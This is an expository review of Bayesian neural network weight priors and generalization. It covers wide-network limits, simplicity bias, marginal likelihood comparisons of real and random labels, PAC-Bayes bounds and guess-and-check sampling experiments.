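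Hron, Novak and colleagues (2022) supplied the joint description in *Wide Bayesian neural networks have a simple weight posterior*, for Gaussian noise and a linear output layer. Once the earlier layers are fixed, the output layer is an ordinary linear regression, and its weights θ have a Gaussian posterior with some mean μ and covariance Σ. Replacing θ by

φ = Σ^(−1/2) (θ − μ)

turns that posterior back into a standard Gaussian. The earlier layers keep their original weights. After this change, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prior and the posterior, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, goes to zero as all the hidden layers widen. What the network has learned is then contained in μ and Σ, which map a draw from the prior to weights that fit the data.

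Without the change of variables, the divergence approaches that between the Gaussian process's prior and posterior over functions, which is a fixed positive number for a given dataset. With one training example labelled 1, a prior output variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, their formula gives about 97 nats (units of natural logarithm), however many weights the network has. Spread over millions of weights, a divergence of this size can be too small to notice in any one of them. A posterior over weights that looks like the prior is therefore not evidence that the BNN has failed to learn.

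### What a fixed kernel loses

In a network of finite width, each setting of the hidden weights has its own kernel, computed from the features that its hidden units detect. Bayes' rule gives more probability to hidden weights whose kernels make the training labels likely, and this is how a BNN learns features. As the layers widen, each kernel becomes an average over more units, until practically every draw from the prior has the same kernel. The labels then no longer favour one setting of the hidden weights over another. The Gaussian process still learns from data, but training does not change its kernel, which measures the similarity between inputs.

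Radford Neal, who first proved the Gaussian-process limit, called it "disappointing" for this reason. In *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks* (2021), Pleiss and Cunningham tried to measure what is lost as width grows. To separate this loss from the gain in functions that a wider network can normally represent, they used deep Gaussian processes, which stack one Gaussian process on another. These can represent very complex functions even with one unit per layer. A two-layer model of width 1 fitted a noisy step function well because its first layer learned to stretch the input around the jump. Wider models fitted the step worse and approached a single Gaussian process whose kernel treats every part of the input range alike.

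They found a similar pattern in Bayesian neural networks and in ordinary networks trained with a penalty on squared weights. On small datasets with few input variables, networks with at most 16 hidden units did best on test data. On CIFAR-10, sufficiently deep networks did best with around 500 units and got worse with more. The decline did not necessarily appear in networks trained with little or no penalty, which have no close Bayesian counterpart.

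A fixed kernel can still suit a problem well. Pleiss and Cunningham note that infinite-width models beat finite networks in some earlier comparisons but did worse on more complex tasks. Wilson and Izmailov advise against treating infinite-width models as direct replacements for finite networks, because a model can learn useful representations only if it can learn its kernel.

The limit describes a practical network more closely when the network is wide relative to the amount of data. Hron and colleagues (2022) used the change of variables to speed up posterior sampling, which should work best where the theory applies. In a fully connected network with 1,024 units per layer, it made sampling about ten times as efficient, even with 40,960 training images. In a convolutional network with 512 channels in its widest layers, the gain was more than tenfold with 1,024 images but almost nothing with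 10,240. They suggest that 10,240 images may be too many for the theory to apply at that width, or that the sampler may still have been far from the posterior after three million steps.

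## What kinds of functions does the standard prior favour?

One can see which functions a weight prior favours by repeatedly drawing weights from it and recording the labels the untrained network gives to every possible input. If there are few enough inputs, the same functions recur, and their frequencies estimate the function prior P(f).

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this for a network with seven binary inputs, one binary output and two hidden layers of 40 units. The units were ReLUs (rectified linear units), which leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Seven binary inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so each function is a list of 128 labels, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) such lists. The network can produce almost all of these functions.

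If every function were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly all be different. In the experiment, some functions appeared over and over. Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by frequency and found that the r-th most common had a probability close to

P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (88.7 r)

This formula, a version of Zipf's law, has no adjustable constants. It gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%, and each doubling of the rank adds roughly 1/128 of the total probability. The 2⁶⁴ most common functions therefore have about half the prior probability, although they make up fewer than one in 10¹⁹ of all functions. Ten billion draws can only reveal probabilities down to about one in ten billion, so most of the estimated range of 39 orders of magnitude is extrapolation. Drawing the weights from a uniform distribution instead of a Gaussian, or changing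 their variance, hardly affected the curve.

### Measuring simplicity

The most common functions were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured a function's complexity with a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression, because no procedure can compute the ideal measure, Kolmogorov complexity, for every function. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the function's list of labels. The Lempel–Ziv method reads this list from one end and cuts it into pieces, ending each piece as soon as it differs from everything earlier in the list. The complexity is log₂ 128 = 7 times the number of pieces, averaged over reading the list forwards and backwards. The two constant functions have a complexity of 7 by definition.

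With the inputs in counting order, from 0000000 to 1111111, some examples are:

| Function | List of labels | Pieces | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 000000… | – | 7 |
| Copy the last input | 010101… | 3 | 21 |
| Copy the fourth input | eight 0s, eight 1s, and so on | 4 | 28 |
| Typical random labelling | no pattern | 18 or more | about 130 or more |

Small differences on this scale mean little. For example, copying the last input and copying the fourth input have different complexities only because of the order of the list. A prior with independent, identically distributed weights treats all inputs alike, so it gives the two functions the same probability. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends on the order, and found similar patterns with other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function.

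The probabilities stayed under a bound of the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the complexity and the constants a and b do not depend on f. The bound comes from algorithmic information theory. At most 1,000 functions can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, so about 10 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. Those bits, together with a description of the network and the prior, fully describe the function. The network's description is short because its architecture is so regular. A function without a short description therefore cannot have a high probability.

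The evidence for simplicity bias comes from the counts, since this reasoning does not show that a prior is biased. A uniform prior satisfies the same bound with suitable constants, and the bound also allows some simple functions to be improbable.

Counting how often each labelling is drawn doesn't work for 1,000 real images, because two possible labels give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings and no draw repeats. For a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Valle Pérez and colleagues instead estimated the probability of each drawn labelling from the corresponding Gaussian process. They measured complexity by how densely the boundaries between classes lie around the images. Among 250 random draws, labellings with fewer boundaries were more probable. They could check the Gaussian-process approximation directly only on tiny sets. For ten MNIST images of handwritten digits, it agreed closely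 with frequencies from ten million draws of a fully connected network.

### How strong the bias has to be

A prior that only mildly prefers simple functions still puts most of its mass on complex ones, because complex functions are far more numerous. About 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity gets the same total mass. If the probability falls only half as fast, as 2^(−K/2), the functions of complexity 128 together have 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times the mass of those of complexity 28.

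In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues varied the strength of the bias to study this effect. Earlier experiments could not do this, so it was hard to rule out that some other property of the networks caused their good performance. They replaced the ReLU with tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. When a tanh network's weights are large, each layer amplifies small differences between inputs, and after several layers even similar inputs have nearly unrelated outputs. Theorists call this the chaotic regime. ReLU networks do not behave this way. Without offsets, multiplying all their weights by ten only multiplies the output by a positive number, which changes no labels.

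In one experiment, researchers drew 100 million weight settings for a tanh network with seven inputs and ten layers of 40 units, at several values of the weight scale σ_w. With σ_w = 1, the prior resembled that of a ReLU network and spread its mass almost evenly over the levels of complexity. With σ_w = 8, most of the mass lay on complex functions. Even then, the researchers estimated that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function.

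A rough calculation shows why a factor of 10²⁵ can be too small. With two labels that the prior treats alike, each clean training example removes at best about half of the prior mass that still fits. A target function with prior probability P therefore needs about log₂(1/P) examples, or more, before it outweighs everything else:

| Prior | Probability of a very simple function | Examples needed, at least |
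|---|---|---|
| ReLU network (most common function) | about 1 in 90 | about 7 |
| tanh network, σ_w = 8 | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | about 45 |
| Uniform over all functions | about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ | 128, which is every input |

Mingard and colleagues then trained the tanh networks to fit 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64, with 1,000 random starts for each target function. On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 8 made significantly more errors than those with σ_w = 1. On very complex targets, both did badly. A learner with a uniform prior did no better than chance, as expected. The networks with σ_w = 1 usually learned a function simpler than the target, while those with σ_w = 8 usually learned a more complex one.

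Larger starting weights could also have harmed generalization by changing the training process. To check this, Mingard and colleagues used Bayes' rule to predict the results, multiplying the prior mass at each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level fit the training data. These predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks, which supports the prior as the explanation, although how closely training follows the posterior is a separate question.

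The same pattern appeared with images. Fully connected tanh networks, trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, made more test errors as the weight scale σ_w or the depth increased. On the MNIST images, untrained networks with σ_w = 2 produced far more complex labellings than those with σ_w = 1. The advantage of networks more strongly biased towards simple functions shrank when the experimenters made the target more complex by corrupting some labels.

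*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, considers an infinitely wide tanh network. As the depth and the weight scale both go to infinity, the outputs at any two different inputs become uncorrelated. All labellings are then equally probable, so the training labels give no information about the labels of other inputs. Small weights and large offsets lead to the opposite extreme, where all outputs become perfectly correlated and only constant functions remain. A Gaussian weight prior can therefore produce either extreme or a useful prior over functions between them.

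The earlier version also includes the parity function, a target on which simplicity bias hurts performance. The function returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. A person can state this rule in one sentence, but it is not simple by the standard of these priors, because flipping any single input changes the answer. Networks that tend to give similar inputs the same label can therefore do worse than chance on it, and the networks in the experiment sometimes did.

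### Simplicity depends on the architecture

The difference between ReLU and tanh is part of a wider pattern. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, drew random weights for many architectures and evaluated each network on a regular grid of points, which for two inputs gives a small greyscale picture of the function. They measured its complexity in three ways:

- the average frequency of the waves needed to build the picture, so that a smooth gradient scores low and fine speckle scores high
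- the average order of the polynomials needed to build it
- how well the list of output values compresses

The three measures largely agreed. Most of the draws came from uniform distributions over the weights, but Gaussian draws led to similar findings. The main effects were:

| Component | Complexity of random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLU units | Low at every depth and weight scale tested |
| Close relatives of ReLU (GELU, Swish, SELU) | Low, rising slightly with depth and weight scale |
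| tanh, sine or Gaussian units | Rises steeply with depth and weight scale |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Very low at any depth |
| Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a fixed mean and spread | No longer depends on weight scale |
| Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do | Higher, even with ReLU units |
| More units per layer | No change |

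Almost all the random ReLU networks computed low-complexity functions. ReLU networks can also represent complex functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights that random draws are very unlikely to produce.

Teney and colleagues also built a network whose weights are the strengths of waves of every frequency, so that it has no preference among frequencies. With random weights, it produces functions that look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it like any other network, but they found it practically useless. Across ordinary architectures, the complexity of the untrained network correlated strongly with that of the trained one. An architecture that prefers more complex functions can generalize better on tasks that require them, such as arithmetic with remainders.

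Whether the standard prior favours simple functions depends on the architecture. For ReLU networks, it does so across a wide range of weight scales. For deep tanh networks, the answer depends on the weight scale, so the usual independent Gaussian prior may or may not favour simple functions.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, combine components that lower complexity (residual connections and layer normalization) with one that raises it (attention). Teney and colleagues found that transformers with random weights produce sequences of low complexity, and that changing the components shifts this bias. The 2026 review *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* cites a finding that transformers have a stronger simplicity bias than LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences. Another 2026 review, *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, mentions recent work arguing that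 transformers have structural biases before training.

The bias may even be too strong for some problems. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of learning parity from noisy labels, cites evidence that researchers can construct noisy datasets from which transformers fail to learn because their bias towards simple functions is so strong. But that evidence comes from trained networks, so it reflects the training algorithm as well as the prior. No evidence for large transformers is as direct as the seven-input counts, because random draws from their prior never repeat a function.

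### Structure that suits images

The standard prior can also favour functions that give similar outputs to images of the same class, which simplicity alone would not ensure. Wilson and Izmailov tested this with LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, on MNIST images of the digits 0, 1, 2, 4 and 7. They drew weights from N(0, α²I), recorded one of the network's outputs for each image, and calculated how strongly the outputs for each pair of images were correlated across draws. At every α they tried, the average correlation was higher for pairs showing the same digit than for pairs showing different digits. The correlations fell slightly as α grew.

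A small difference in correlation can have a large effect on predictions once some labels are known. Suppose the outputs are jointly Gaussian, with a correlation of 0.95 between images of the same digit and 0.9 between images of different digits. The difference is hard to notice in a single draw, because two images have outputs of the same sign 90% of the time if they show the same digit and 86% of the time if they don't. But if the output is +1 for one image of a 2 and −1 for one image of a 7, the output for a new image of a 2 has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29, so it is positive with a probability of more than 95%. If all the correlations were 0.9, that probability would still be 50%.

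The LeNet-5 result is fairly weak evidence. Two images of the same digit usually have more pixels in common than images of different digits, so any prior that favours functions with similar outputs for similar inputs should show some of the same pattern. MNIST is also an easy case, because pixel overlap is a much weaker guide to the class of a photograph.

Wilson and Izmailov cite a stronger result on photographs, from the same 2016 paper by Zhang and colleagues that introduced the random-label experiment. A classifier with a Gaussian kernel, applied directly to CIFAR-10 pixels, reached 54% test accuracy. When the images first passed through an untrained convolutional network with random weights, accuracy rose to 71%. A penalty on squared weights added only 2 percentage points. The random network was not trained on any labels, so the 17-point gain came from its architecture and random weights.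 Zhang and colleagues' best network trained without explicit regularization reached 86%. The gain closes about half the gap between 54% and that figure, although the methods are too different for an exact comparison.

Wilson and Izmailov's other example is the deep image prior, which Ulyanov and colleagues introduced in 2018. It uses a randomly initialized convolutional network to remove noise from an image, fill in missing parts or increase the resolution, without learning from any other images. Wilson and Izmailov take its success as evidence that random convolutional networks capture the low-level statistics of images. But the method adjusts the network's weights to fit the damaged image, so its results depend on gradient descent as well as on the prior. The results also concern image texture, and a prior could model texture well without capturing which objects belong to the same class.

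### Draws that put every image in one class

In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that a single draw from a standard prior tended to assign nearly all CIFAR-10 images to the same class. Wilson and Izmailov reproduced this with a 20-layer residual network and the prior N(0, 10 I), which gives each weight a standard deviation of about 3.2. The favoured class differed from draw to draw, so the average over 200 draws looked reasonable, but hardly any single draw resembled a useful classifier.

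Wilson and Izmailov blame the scale of the outputs. The softmax function converts a classifier's outputs into probabilities, making each class's probability proportional to the exponential of its output. If one class's output is 10 higher than another's, the odds between them are about 22,000 to 1. Reducing the standard deviation of the last layer's weights from 3.2 to the standard value of 0.24 shrinks that difference to about 0.76 and the odds to about 2 to 1. Draws from the prior with smaller α did spread their probability over several classes.

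This answers the complaint about confidence, but only part of the complaint about functions. Shrinking the last layer's outputs does not change which class ranks first for any image. If a network drawn from the prior ranks one class first for nearly every image, it still does so, only with less confidence. Rescaling the earlier layers may change the ranking, but not in a plain ReLU network without bias terms.

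Wilson and Izmailov also show that the preference for one class disappears quickly with data. They kept the overly large variance, compared posterior samples after 10, 100 and 1,000 training examples, and found that the posterior soon corrected the scale of the outputs. The samples came from an approximate posterior, but the result is plausible. A prior with a strong simplicity bias ought to produce many nearly constant draws, because constant functions are the simplest possible, and with clean labels, two training images from different classes are enough to rule out every constant function.

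Once the data rule out constant functions, predictions depend on how the prior divides its remaining mass among the functions that fit. Wilson and Izmailov therefore consider the correlations between outputs far more important than the outputs' scale. The data quickly correct a wrong scale, but the correlations still affect predictions even with very large datasets.

### From simplicity to generalization

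For small ReLU networks with simple targets, the counts show that standard priors favour functions that generalize, contrary to Gelada and Buckman's suspicion that these priors are generalization-agnostic. A function that reproduces many random labels is nearly always complex, and the priors make it many orders of magnitude less probable than a simple correct function. This advantage disappears when the correct function is itself complex.

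How useful this is in practice depends on whether real tasks are simple in the sense that the prior favours. Some indirect evidence suggests they are. Mingard and colleagues cite estimates that MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, vary in only about 15 independent ways, and that CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values, vary in about 35. But these estimates describe only the images, and the rule that assigns labels to them can still be complicated. Mingard and colleagues also say that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet checked whether different measures of complexity agree on popular image datasets, as they do for functions of seven binary inputs.

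A simple function can also be wrong. If nearly all the training photographs of cows show grass, a rule that detects green backgrounds may fit the data almost as well as one that recognizes cows, and it is probably simpler. A prior that favours simplicity could give more probability to the background rule, and the BNN would confidently mislabel a cow on a beach. Teney and colleagues suggest countering such shortcuts with architectures biased towards more complex functions, but they warn that matching the target's complexity is not enough for good generalization.

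The random-feature result avoids some of these difficulties because it uses real photographs and their real classes. It shows that a convolutional architecture with random weights captures useful similarities between photographs. But the 71% accuracy was reached by fitting a separate classifier to the labels, so it does not measure how much prior mass lies on networks that label photographs correctly. For CIFAR-10, then, the draws show that the prior has a helpful bias, but not that the bias is strong enough for functions that label an unseen photograph correctly to outweigh those that label it incorrectly.

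## Does the standard prior give real labels more probability than random ones?

Random draws from the prior almost never reproduce the labels of a real image dataset, so counting draws cannot show how probable those labels are. That probability is the marginal likelihood, p(D). Comparing p(D) for real and random labels directly tests Gelada and Buckman's criticism, because every prediction a BNN makes is a ratio of two marginal likelihoods.

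To see this, write D + (x, y) for the training set with one more example, the input x with label y. The BNN's probability for y at x is the average of p(y | x, w) over the posterior, so

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(D | w) p(w) dw / p(D) = p(D + (x, y)) / p(D)

Dividing this equation for the right label y by the same equation for a wrong label y′ removes p(D):

p(y | x, D) / p(y′ | x, D) = p(D + (x, y)) / p(D + (x, y′))

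With clean labels and two classes, the right-hand side is the ratio of R(x) to W(x) in the prior-mass condition. The formula also applies to networks that output probabilities.

Adding the training examples one at a time gives the chain rule:

log p(D) = log p(y₁ | x₁) + log p(y₂ | x₂, D₁) + … + log p(yₙ | xₙ, Dₙ₋₁)

Here Dᵢ is the first i examples. Each term scores the BNN's prediction of the next label from the labels before it. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) points out that the late terms resemble performance on test data, but the early terms count just as much and may have little to do with that performance.

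### The score of a blind prior

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so there are 10^50,000 ways to label them. A prior that is uniform over these labellings gives each one a probability of 10^−50,000. The log probability is −115,129 nats, or −2.303 nats per label, which is equivalent to giving every label a probability of 10%.

No prior can average better than −115,129 on random labels. The probabilities of all the labellings sum to 1, so at most one labelling in a million can be more than a million times as probable as the average. A systematic gap between the scores for real and random labels therefore shows that the prior does not treat them alike. A score well above −115,129 for the real labels would show this on its own.

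However, a BNN can refute blindness with predictions barely better than chance. A BNN that gave every true label a probability of 11% instead of 10% would be nearly useless, but its score would be 4,766 nats higher, and the true labelling would be about 10^2,070 times as probable as under the blind prior.

### Corrupting the labels

Wilson and Izmailov's Gaussian process fits random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly but reached only 72.8% training accuracy on the true labels, probably because of how they built it. To save computation, they combined ten binary classifiers, each trained on all the images of one class and only 10,000 images from the other nine. The cat classifier is not trained on most of the dog images, so it can give a high score to a dog that looks like a cat. With random labels, the images in a "class" have nothing in common, and this kind of confusion mostly disappears.

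Wilson and Izmailov tested how much probability the prior gives to noisy labels by replacing a growing fraction of the training labels with random ones and estimating the marginal likelihood each time. A partly corrupted dataset closely resembles the enlarged training set in Gelada and Buckman's definition, so its marginal likelihood measures the prior mass of functions like h.

Wilson and Izmailov did this for a Gaussian process on two of the CIFAR-10 classes and for a 20-layer residual network on all ten. In both cases the estimate fell as label corruption increased, even though both models could still fit fully random labels. One NeurIPS reviewer of their paper agreed with this account of the random-label puzzle, but thought it should have been clear from the start and that the experiment added little.

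The Gaussian-process result is the more reliable of the two. Its estimate is a variational lower bound, which is below the true value by the divergence between the approximate and exact posteriors. In principle, this gap could grow with corruption and cause the decline by itself. But the posterior of a Gaussian-process classifier normally has a single peak, which a Gaussian can approximate well.

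The network's posterior has many peaks, but the Laplace approximation estimates the marginal likelihood from the height and width of only one. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate the resulting error using a model with one parameter w, a uniform prior between −α and α, and data centred on sin(w). A larger α spreads the prior more thinly but also includes more values of w that fit the data equally well, so the true marginal likelihood stays about the same. The Laplace estimate keeps falling because it still counts only one peak.

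Wilson and Izmailov also ignored correlations between weights when estimating the width. They turned off weight decay to let the network fit the random labels, so training did not account for the Gaussian prior and may not have ended at a peak of the posterior. Their curve for the network shows that true labels look better than random ones near the solutions training finds, but it cannot show how much prior mass lies elsewhere.

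### Evidence from generalization bounds

A different line of work gives firmer numbers for a simpler task. PAC-Bayes theorems (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") bound the error of a network with randomly drawn weights. Fix a prior P over the weights before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples, every distribution Q over the weights satisfies

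kl(training error of Q, true error of Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (m − 1)

The left-hand side measures the gap between the two error rates. On the right, KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the prior P. If Q fits the training data and is close to P, its true error must be low. A bound is vacuous when it allows an error rate of 100%.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, applied such a theorem to MNIST, with the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on 55,000 images by stochastic gradient descent. Starting from each solution, they then adjusted a Gaussian Q to make the bound as small as possible. These are the results for a network with one hidden layer of 600 units:

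| | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training error of the trained network | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Test error of the trained network | 1.8% | 50.8% |
| Training error of networks drawn from Q | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Test error of networks drawn from Q | 3.4% | 50.3% |
| KL(Q‖P), in nats | 5,144 | 201,131 |
| Upper bound on the error of Q | 16.1% | vacuous |

For five larger or deeper variants of the network, the true-label bounds ranged from 17.0% to 22.3%. These bounds are loose, but they are based on a theorem and use no test data.

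The same numbers also put a floor under the marginal likelihood. For any Q,

log p(D) ≥ (average of log p(D | w) over Q) − KL(Q‖P)

If the likelihood assumes that each label is wrong with probability 2.8%, networks drawn from Q have an average log-likelihood of about −7,025 nats on the true labels. Subtracting 5,144 gives a lower bound of about −12,170 nats on the log-probability of the true labels under P. A blind prior gives 55,000 two-class labels a log-probability of −38,123 nats, so P makes the true labels at least 10^11,000 times as probable as a blind prior does. By the chain rule, the probabilities that the BNN gives to successive true labels have a geometric mean of at least 80%, including the first few labels, which it predicts at about chance.

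This result is about the exact posterior, so Gelada and Buckman's suspicion that the exact posterior might be useless is wrong for this task and prior. The true lower bound may be much higher, since Dziugaite and Roy note that their calculation ignores the network's many symmetries.

P differs slightly from the standard prior. Dziugaite and Roy centred it on the random starting weights instead of zero, which the theorem allows because those weights do not depend on the labels. They also chose its variance from a fixed grid after seeing the data, which adds a penalty of roughly ten nats. The centring probably matters little. Drawing a random start and adding Gaussian noise is almost the same as drawing from one wider Gaussian centred on zero, apart from the first layer's offsets, which all started at 0.1. The marginal likelihood under the wider prior is an average over the random starts, so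 if even one start in a thousand did as well as theirs, the floor would drop by only about 7 nats.

The vacuous bound in the other column does not prove that random labels are improbable, because a better Q might exist. Dziugaite and Roy note that the procedure should ideally have let the training error rise to nearly 50% and brought the divergence close to zero. But the gap of about 26,000 nats does not depend on that bound, because no prior can give random labels an average log probability above −38,123 nats.

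### Later bounds

Many later bounds are tighter but reveal less about the standard prior, because they replace it. In *Learning Expressive Priors for Generalization and Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2023), Schnaus, Lee and colleagues obtain non-vacuous bounds by using the approximate posterior from an earlier task as the prior for a new one. Other researchers tighten the bound by compressing the network, either removing weights or storing them with less precision, but Lotfi and colleagues observe that such compression makes the network itself generalize worse.

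*Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime* (2025) studies the Gibbs algorithm, which is closer to sampling from a BNN posterior. It draws weights with probability proportional to the prior times a factor that shrinks exponentially as the training loss grows. When the loss is the negative log-likelihood and the temperature is 1, this distribution is the BNN posterior. The paper's bounds come close to the test error on correctly labelled MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and remain valid upper bounds when the labels are random. The contrast between true and random labels in such bounds therefore extends beyond handwritten digits.

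*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) presents an efficient way to estimate the probability that a Gaussian or uniform prior gives to the region of weights around a trained network where its behaviour stays nearly the same. It includes an estimate for Pythia 31M, a small language model. Like the Laplace approximation, the method is local, so it misses the mass of equally good networks outside that region.

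### High marginal likelihood and good predictions

Lotfi and colleagues, who include both Izmailov and Wilson, later warned against treating the marginal likelihood as a measure of generalization. In one of their examples, the data are 100 noisy points from a sum of waves with nine frequencies. One model contains all nine frequencies, and the other contains only the lowest three, so it cannot represent the true function. After about 50 points the nine-frequency model predicts better. Yet the three-frequency model has the higher log marginal likelihood, 53.8 against 28.9 (these are densities, so the logarithms can be positive), and keeps its lead until there are 297 points. The nine-frequency model starts with a vague prior and predicts the first few points very badly, and the log marginal likelihood adds up the scores for all the points, including those early ones. With a prior that shrinks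 the higher-frequency terms, the nine-frequency model does well with both little data and a lot.

The same thing can happen with neural networks. Lotfi and colleagues compared 25 convolutional and residual architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using Laplace estimates of the marginal likelihood. With a narrow weight prior, architectures with higher marginal likelihood tended to have higher test accuracy. As the prior widened, the correlation turned negative, although the prior's width hardly affected the accuracies. This is partly because the Laplace approximation penalizes networks for having many weights.

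A high marginal likelihood can mislead too. A prior concentrated on a single overfitted solution makes the training labels extremely probable but generalizes badly. Such a prior can only be built after seeing the labels, which is why PAC-Bayes theorems require the prior to be fixed in advance. Lotfi and colleagues cite an upper bound on the expected test loss of a posterior sample that falls as the marginal likelihood rises. It holds when the prior is fixed in advance and the loss is bounded.

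These examples all compare priors on the same labels, whereas the random-label test compares labels under the same prior. The critique therefore does not support the idea that the prior treats real and random labels alike. It does show that the full marginal likelihood is a poor guide to how well a BNN predicts once it has seen all the data. Lotfi and colleagues suggest dropping the early terms of the chain rule, which leaves what they call the conditional marginal likelihood. In their comparison of architectures, this quantity correlated positively with test accuracy for both narrow and wide priors, though the largest convolutional networks, which were overconfident, did not fit the trend well.

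### How large the preference has to be

Suppose a test example has two possible labels. For a BNN to give the right one a probability of 99%, the log marginal likelihood of the training set plus the test example must be ln 99, or 4.6 nats, higher with the right label than with the wrong one. These log marginal likelihoods have magnitudes of thousands or tens of thousands of nats, so a 1% error in estimating one of them can easily be larger than the difference between them.

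The slope of the corruption curves could in principle answer the question. Changing one training label from right to wrong lowers the log marginal likelihood by the log odds that a BNN trained on all the other examples would give the right label over the wrong one. In the two-class problem, which has 10,000 training images, changing the first 100 labels should lower it by about 460 nats if the odds are typically 99 to 1, but by only about 40 if the BNN is 60% sure of the right labels. The curve falls in both cases, so a downward slope alone does not distinguish a BNN that predicts reliably from one that does only slightly better than chance.

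None of these estimates is precise enough to measure that slope for networks of practical size. Lotfi and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet successfully applied the more accurate sampling-based estimates of the marginal likelihood to models with millions of weights. The 80% floor for MNIST is an average over the whole training sequence on an easy task, so it does not show how confident the BNN is about any particular unseen image. The count by Pakman and colleagues comes closest to a direct measurement, but it covers only much smaller networks with binary weights.

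## Do randomly drawn networks that fit the data generalize?

With clean labels, one can sample a BNN's exact posterior without using a training algorithm at all. The method, which researchers call guess and check, is to draw random networks until one of them fits:

1. Draw a full set of weights from the weight prior.
2. Run the network on every training input.
3. If it gets any label wrong, discard the weights and go back to step 1.
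4. If it gets every label right, keep the weights and test the network on unseen inputs.

The procedure never adjusts the weights, so a function f with prior probability P(f) that fits the training set D makes up a share P(f)/P(D) of the kept draws. Bayes' rule gives the same result when the likelihood is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 otherwise. The average test accuracy of the kept networks therefore estimates R(x)/(R(x) + W(x)), averaged over the test inputs. If that accuracy is better than chance, the reason must lie in the architecture and the weight prior. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) states the volume hypothesis as the claim that networks would still generalize if guess and check replaced gradient descent.

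The drawback is the number of draws needed. A random draw fits the data with probability P(D), so finding one network that fits takes 1/P(D) draws on average. By the chain rule, P(D) is the product of the probabilities that the BNN gives to each label in turn, so every new example multiplies it by another number below 1. If the prior makes every labelling equally likely, 32 examples with two classes take about 4.3 billion draws, and 30 examples with ten classes take 10³⁰. A helpful prior reduces the number of draws, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of examples. If the BNN typically gives the next label a probability of 80%, 32 examples take about 1,300 draws, but 320 examples take about 10³¹.

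### Two classes and up to 32 examples

Chiang, Ni and colleagues reported in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023) that guess and check reaches test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) when there are few training examples. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, to distinguish two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images using between 2 and 32 examples. For guess and check, they drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept networks that fit the training images. Such a network can classify every training image correctly and still get 10,000 test images wrong, so fitting the training data did not guarantee generalization, but the random networks did much better than linear models.

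The comparison with SGD depends on how one groups the networks. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, multiplying its weights by a large number brings its training loss closer to zero without changing how it classifies any image. Chiang and colleagues therefore normalized each layer's weights before computing the loss, then compared random and trained networks whose normalized losses fell in the same narrow range. In slides for a talk on the paper, they acknowledge that SGD would do "much much better" without this grouping, because most of the networks found by guess and check have higher losses.

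Grouping networks by loss tests whether those that separate the classes equally well also generalize equally well, regardless of how they were found. But low-loss networks are rare among the random networks that fit the data, so a posterior sample usually has a higher loss. Judging the prior therefore requires measuring how well all the random networks that fit the data generalize on average.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, reran the experiment and reported that average. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, and 2,000 LeNets from each method, guess and check averaged 82.8% test accuracy and SGD 83.6%. When SGD started from the usual smaller weights (Kaiming initialization) instead of weights between −1 and 1, it reached 96.3%. The larger weights give LeNet very large outputs, so its loss is almost zero as soon as it classifies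 every training image correctly. The gradients then become tiny and training practically stops, with the boundary between the classes still close to some of the images.

The change did not improve guess and check. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network without offsets does not change the labels it predicts, so guess and check still draws the same functions in the same proportions. Drawing the weights from a Gaussian instead of a uniform distribution also made no major difference, so the 82.8% applies approximately to the standard prior too.

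Peleg and Hein also took networks that guess and check had found, which already fitted the training images perfectly, and trained them further with SGD. This improved test accuracy in almost all cases. They conclude that, at least with so few examples, the functions SGD finds occupy only a small part of the volume of functions that fit the training data.

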